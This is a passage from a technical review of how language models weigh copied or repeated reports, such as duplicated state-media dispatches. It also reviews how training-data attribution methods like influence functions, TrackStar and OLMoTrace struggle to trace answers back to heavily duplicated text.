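The two small open models, Llama and Phi-4, accepted far more false claims when three outlets carried the same text, and adding a note about the shared source made no significant difference. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% with a single report to 76% with three copies, a statistically insignificant increase, but it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. With the note, it accepted none of the false claims, and none of the true claims about invented people either. If it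 had interpreted the note correctly, its rate would have returned to about 64%. The note apparently worked as a warning against the claim, so a government could discredit an accurate report by having it falsely labelled a copy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) also found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the prompt verifies it.

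Krishna and colleagues had more success when they labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine the evidence trial by trial. For two further medical claims, this reduced GPT-5.5's error rate from 80% to zero, and the model still counted a separate trial as independent support. Results for four small open models were mixed, partly because many of their answers did not follow the required format.

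Counting each source once is right only if its reports add nothing to one another. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested this rule on four recent commercial models, using puzzles with a known correct probability. Each puzzle had two sources with three reports each, and each report had a 0.65 probability of being right. The prompt also stated how closely a source's reports depended on each other.

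Suppose all six reports agree and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If each source's reports merely repeat one another, there are two pieces of evidence and the correct probability is

0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) = 0.78.

If all six reports err independently, the exponent is 6 and the correct probability is 0.98. Counting only the earliest report from each source gives 0.78 in both cases.

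Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly. When the reports were independent, their answers were almost perfect without the rule, and following it raised their average squared error by 0.044. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rule raised the error by 0.030 when the reports were independent and lowered it by 0.030 when each source's reports always agreed. GPT-6 Luna seldom followed the rule exactly, but its answers improved slightly even when the reports were independent.

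Unlike the other experiments on copies in prompts, this one compares stated confidence with a correct value, so it provides direct evidence about calibration. The results suggest that some current models can weigh evidence well when the prompt spells out how the reports are related, but web pages rarely include that information.

### Merging copies before the model answers

A system can also remove copies before the model sees them. Metales and colleagues inserted invented claims into real news articles and used a program to group the articles that appeared to be copies. A model then saw only the earliest report from each group and decided whether to accept the claim. With real reprints, Phi-4 went from accepting 57% of the false claims to accepting 9%, and Llama 3.2 3B went from 56% to 7%. This result was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had used the same text comparison to find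 the reprints.

Rewritten articles are a better test. Comparing five-word sequences, as developers do when they deduplicate training text, linked none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. The researchers therefore added a second check, the share of names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article that are missing from the earlier one:

novelty = (items only in the later article) / (all items in the later article).

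If novelty was below 0.4, the program treated the later article as a copy. With this check, Phi-4's acceptance of false claims in rewritten articles fell from 67% to 14%, and Llama's fell from 62% to 9%. When the rewriting model also invented a few details, acceptance fell only to 34% for Phi-4 and 25% for Llama. Merging also removed copies of true claims, so Phi-4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims and Llama 10 points fewer.

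These tests on real articles used only the two small open models. In a simulation with all four models, merging verbatim copies reduced acceptance of false claims by 10 to 24 points. The reduction was smallest for Gemini Flash because it usually accepted a claim after a single report. None of the tests included an independent report that gave a different figure from the copies. They show that merging stops copies from making a model more likely to accept a false claim, but not that the model would then weigh the ministry's figure correctly against the reporter's.

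The program would also have trouble if journalists had written the four versions of the press release in their own words. It recognised only 17% of real article pairs that shared a source but differed in wording, because journalists add names and figures of their own. It wrongly merged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. The text comparison caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but the probability of missing at least one of three copies is still 1 − 0.92³, or 0.22. One missed copy matters more in retrieved text than in a training corpus, because the model then gets two pages with the ministry's figure and one with the reporter's. Merging had no effect when two outlets made the same false claim without copying each other, as they might if a government told both what to report.

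Better software cannot fully solve this problem if it uses only what the pages report. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this for two reports that agree. If each is right with a probability of 0.65, the correct confidence is 0.65 when one is a copy and 0.78 when they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. A system therefore needs other evidence of copying, such as agency credits, outlet ownership or publication times.

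Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) describes a method, developed before large language models, that treats two sources as more likely to be linked if they share false values, because independent sources seldom make the same error. If all four pages misspelled a victim's name the same way, a program could flag a possible common origin even if their other wording differed. But the program would need the correct spelling to detect the error, and when a death toll is disputed, nobody may know the correct figure.

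## Can an answer be traced to the repeated text behind it?

A researcher who suspects that a page in a chatbot's prompt changed the answer can delete the page and ask again. This test is much harder to run on a page in the training data, because the model has already learned from it.

If a corpus contains 80 copies of a ministry's dispatch and a model's answer gives the same figure as the dispatch, that does not show that the copies caused the answer. The model might have learned the figure from an encyclopedia entry that cites the ministry. Official phrases and a favourable slant can also share a cause, such as ordinary writers' admiration for their president, in which case removing the official text might change little. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how the model would have answered without that text. Methods for estimating this are called training-data attribution.

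### What one document contributes

The influence of a document d on an answer y is the change in the model's loss on y when d is missing from the training data:

influence = (average loss on y without d) − (average loss on y with d).

A positive value means that the document made the answer more probable. The averages cover many trained models because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance, so direct measurement takes a lot of computation. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a faster attribution method, directly checks only 50 training examples, and that check took 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model.

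Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the formula as

I(d, y) = −∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d).

∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on the document, a list of how fast that loss changes with each parameter. ∇L(y) is the same for the answer. H, the Hessian, is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around the finished model's parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's gradient into how far the parameters would move if the document had more weight, given the rest of the training data. The raised T means that the result, I, is a single number, the rate at which the loss on y changes as d gains weight in training. I is negative for a helpful document. Removing one of n documents lowers its weight by 1/n, so the loss changes by about −I/n.

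The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is generally true of large neural networks, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite research in which the estimates differed from the results of actual retraining. The Hessian would also have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC, for example, works layer by layer and splits each layer's matrix into two smaller ones.

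### How copies hide one another

Even a perfect estimate can mislead when the text is repeated. In the earlier example, 80 copies of a dispatch give the false death toll, A, and 20 independent reports give the true one, B. If the model matches frequencies exactly, removing documents has the following effects:

| Text removed | Copies left | Reports left | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 0.800 |
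| One copy | 79 | 20 | 0.798 |
| One independent report | 80 | 19 | 0.808 |
| 61 copies | 19 | 20 | 0.487 |
| All copies but one | 1 | 20 | 0.048 |
| All 80 copies | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Removing one copy lowers the probability of A from 80/100 to 79/99, a drop of 0.002. Each copy therefore scores close to zero, although together the copies determine the answer. Removing an independent report changes the probability by 0.008, so a ranking by size of effect would put all 20 reports above every copy of the dispatch. Under greedy sampling, the model would keep giving the false figure until 61 copies were removed.

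Adding up the scores underestimates the copies' combined effect. Eighty drops of 0.002 make 0.16, but removing all the copies lowers the probability by 0.80. In this one-parameter case, the influence function's estimate for a single copy, 0.0020, is almost exactly right, but it estimates the effect of removing that copy while the other 79 stay in place. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that summed document scores do not equal the effect of a group.

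In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how copies of a text hide one another's influence in real models. They took 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and added 100 more in five versions each, with one token of the answer replaced in four of the five. They trained 1,000 GPT-Neo models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, and gave each of the 1,500 records a one-half probability of being in any given model's training data. They calculated each record's influence on itself and on every other record by comparing the models trained with it to those trained without it.

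| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a record on itself | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the original (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Near-duplicates in the training data cut a record's measured influence on itself by about two thirds, even though the models reproduced records with near-duplicates far more closely. A record can therefore have a low influence score even when a model has strongly memorised it. The effect would probably be larger for widely copied news, because the training data here contained, on average, only two of a record's four other versions.

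The last row of the table suggests a way to detect hidden groups. If several documents have almost the same large influence on one text, they may be copies. Meeus and colleagues tried this on a collection of photographs and found one whose influence on itself was 0.6680, while a near-identical photograph's influence on it was 0.6681. But the method requires training hundreds of models, so it can't be used on a commercial system.

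Documents in a prompt can also share the credit for an answer. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested a method that hides random parts of the prompt and records how the answer changes. When a fact appeared in several places, the method split about as much credit among them as it would have given a single source.

### Comparing gradients

Gradient similarity is cheaper than retraining and can cover a whole corpus. The idea is that a document whose gradient points in much the same direction as the answer's would have moved the model towards that answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a version called TrackStar and applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, C4. The score is

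score(d, y) = g(d) · g(y),

where g is the vector R^(−1/2) P (∇L / √V), rescaled to a length of 1. Dividing the gradient by √V, the typical size of each parameter's gradient, stops a few parameters from dominating. P is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536. R^(−1/2) plays down directions that many texts share, such as those due to the format of the question, and does part of the work of H⁻¹. Rescaling keeps long passages from scoring highly just because their gradients are large. Even after compression, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

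Identical copies have identical gradients, so TrackStar would give all 80 copies of the dispatch the same score instead of dividing the credit among them. A researcher could then see that the copies belong together, but would still not know how the answer would change if all of them were removed from the training data.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. BM25 was better at finding passages that state a fact. Its top ten passages included one that stated the fact in 84.5% of cases, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The researchers also trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for BM25's.

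These results differ because a passage can influence an answer without stating it. When the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the passage TrackStar ranked first was about a professor in California also called Alemayehu. The model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name. The model also wrongly answered "English" when asked which language "Présent" is in. One of the passages behind that answer was a website notice that repeatedly said an entry was available only in English and certain other languages.

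Passages that state a fact can also lose influence once the model has learned it. TrackStar's passages stated the fact less often when it had at least 10,000 mentions in C4 than when it was less common. Chang and colleagues suggest that models learn such common facts early, so the finished model's gradients for them are small. If so, a method that uses only the finished model may miss the most heavily repeated political claims.

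### How well the methods find the right documents

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the effect of repetition separately from other difficulties. They taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and varied how many documents taught each fact. For a fact taught by N documents, they counted how many of those documents each attribution method ranked in its top N.

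When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK, another gradient-based method, found about 90% of those documents. When each fact appeared in 50, TRAK found less than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that imitated the test question but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The 50 documents were worded differently, so the experiment tested repeated claims rather than exact copies.

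Yu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the standard score, which averages over every token in a document even though only a few state the fact. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so tokens the model already predicts well have smaller gradients. In the death-toll example, this factor is 0.2 for the false figure and 0.8 for the true one, which is why each independent report counted four times as much as a copy.

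Removing the 1 − p factor and averaging only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The researchers also removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing benchmark's training data and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40% when the documents were ranked using TRAK without the 1 − p factor, compared with 8% using standard TRAK.

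In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark closer to propaganda. They trained models on several thousand short factual statements, having consistently falsified half of the statements about certain subjects, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. Some models then answered that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The researchers checked whether each method could find the altered statements behind such answers, removed the ten statements it ranked highest for each subject, and retrained the models. They ran a similar test on true facts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

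| Method | True facts: supporting documents in the top 50 | True facts: correct answers after removal | Altered facts: supporting documents in the top 50 | Altered facts: false answers after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87% | 39% | 31% | 27% |
| Similarity of the model's internal vectors | 37% | 40% | 63% | 20% |
| LESS (gradients) | 4% | 29% | 49% | 23% |
| Plain gradient similarity | 26% | not reported | 63% | 1% |

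On true facts, LESS found almost none of the documents that stated the answer, yet removing the documents it chose did more damage than removing those BM25 chose. This supports the distinction Chang and colleagues draw between documents that state a fact and documents that influence an answer. BM25 did much worse on altered facts, where it could no longer rely on words shared with the correct answer.

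The retraining results need some caution because Jiao and colleagues tested only questions that one trained model had answered the same way five times. Any newly trained model would probably answer some of them differently. They did not compare their results with the effect of removing ten random statements, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the documents. The differences between methods are better evidence than the size of any one drop.

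The choice of method matters even more when nobody knows the right documents in advance. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, a model's internal states, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little on which documents mattered. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could therefore pick whichever method supports the claim they want. In a dispute over propaganda, a government and its critics would both have a motive to do so.

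### Matching the words of an answer

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the public training data of OLMo models, 4.6 trillion tokens in all, for the exact words of an answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer, each within a single sentence, that occur word for word in the data. It keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer.

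If a stretch of text occurs in more than ten documents, the tool shows ten of them, chosen at random. A user tracing a phrase from the dispatch would see ten websites whether the corpus held 80 copies or 8,000, and might mistake them for ten independent sources. Liu and colleagues say a match should not be read as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true.

Small changes can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. Templated political text would probably cause the same problem.

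Exact matching is also a poor way to trace opinions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B in several languages and found little copied text. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so we would expect its share to be small, but the matches still show little about where the decision came from.

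### Tracing political answers

Most work on political answers in models with public training data has not involved removing text from that data. Ceron and colleagues correlated the stances of models with those of their corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and measures the share of state media in web corpora, which reaches 17.8% in Uyghur. The paper also tests how such articles affect answers when a model retrieves them, but this doesn't show what the model learned in training. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* did remove text, by blocking known propaganda sites and filtering Russian pages on topics where Russian law suppresses other views. To learn what this changed, they would also need a version of the model trained on the unfiltered text.

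A political slant may be harder to trace than a fact because it can be spread across many documents. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to trace toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of training documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

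Researchers outside the companies can do even less with closed models, because they have neither the training data nor the parameters. They can test whether a model completes official phrases, as Waight and colleagues did. A correct completion suggests that the model has seen the text. But near-duplicates make text easier to reproduce, so researchers can trace the completion only to a group of pages, not to a particular website.

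Outsiders can also ask a model the same question in Chinese and in English and compare the answers. The English answer is an imperfect substitute for what a model trained without Chinese state media would say. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would be to change a large model's training data and measure the effect, but training many such models is too expensive.

### Removing the whole group and retraining

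The decisive test is to remove every copy of the text, retrain the model and ask the same questions. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, similarly defines the influence of a group of training examples as the difference between a model trained on everything and one trained without the group. Removing all copies of a single dispatch together takes far fewer training runs than removing them one at a time.

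Removing the whole group shows the text's total effect, but not how much of that effect came from repetition. To measure that, researchers need another model whose corpus keeps one copy, as in the deduplication experiment proposed earlier. In the frequency-matching example, going from 80 copies to one lowers the probability of the false figure from 0.80 to 0.048, and removing the last copy lowers it to zero, so nearly all of the effect would come from repetition. If the probability instead stayed close to 0.80 with one copy, the number of copies would hardly matter.

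*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, compared models retrained without the sentences thought to support a grammatical rule with models retrained without a random group of sentences of the same size. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones in all 75 comparisons. A test on political text needs a similar control, and the randomly removed text should resemble the official text in length, date and language.

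*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that takes less computation, for models whose developers publish versions saved during training. Researchers choose test questions, find the matching documents in one stretch of the training data, edit or replace them, and rerun only that part of training. The team applied this to factual knowledge and gender bias, and concluded that current methods for finding the relevant documents do not fully account for what a model learns.

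Rerunning only part of the training can miss most of the effect of a text that appears throughout. If the 80 copies are spread evenly and researchers remove only those in the last tenth of training, 72 remain, and a model that matches frequencies would still give the false figure a probability of 0.78. A full test would have to start from the beginning or from a version of the model saved before the first copy appeared.

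Researchers would also underestimate the dispatch's influence if the software missed the 19 copies that editors had altered. They should therefore repeat the test with looser definitions of the group, adding near-duplicates, translations and paraphrases. If the answers keep changing as the definition widens, the earlier searches probably left some of the influential text in place.
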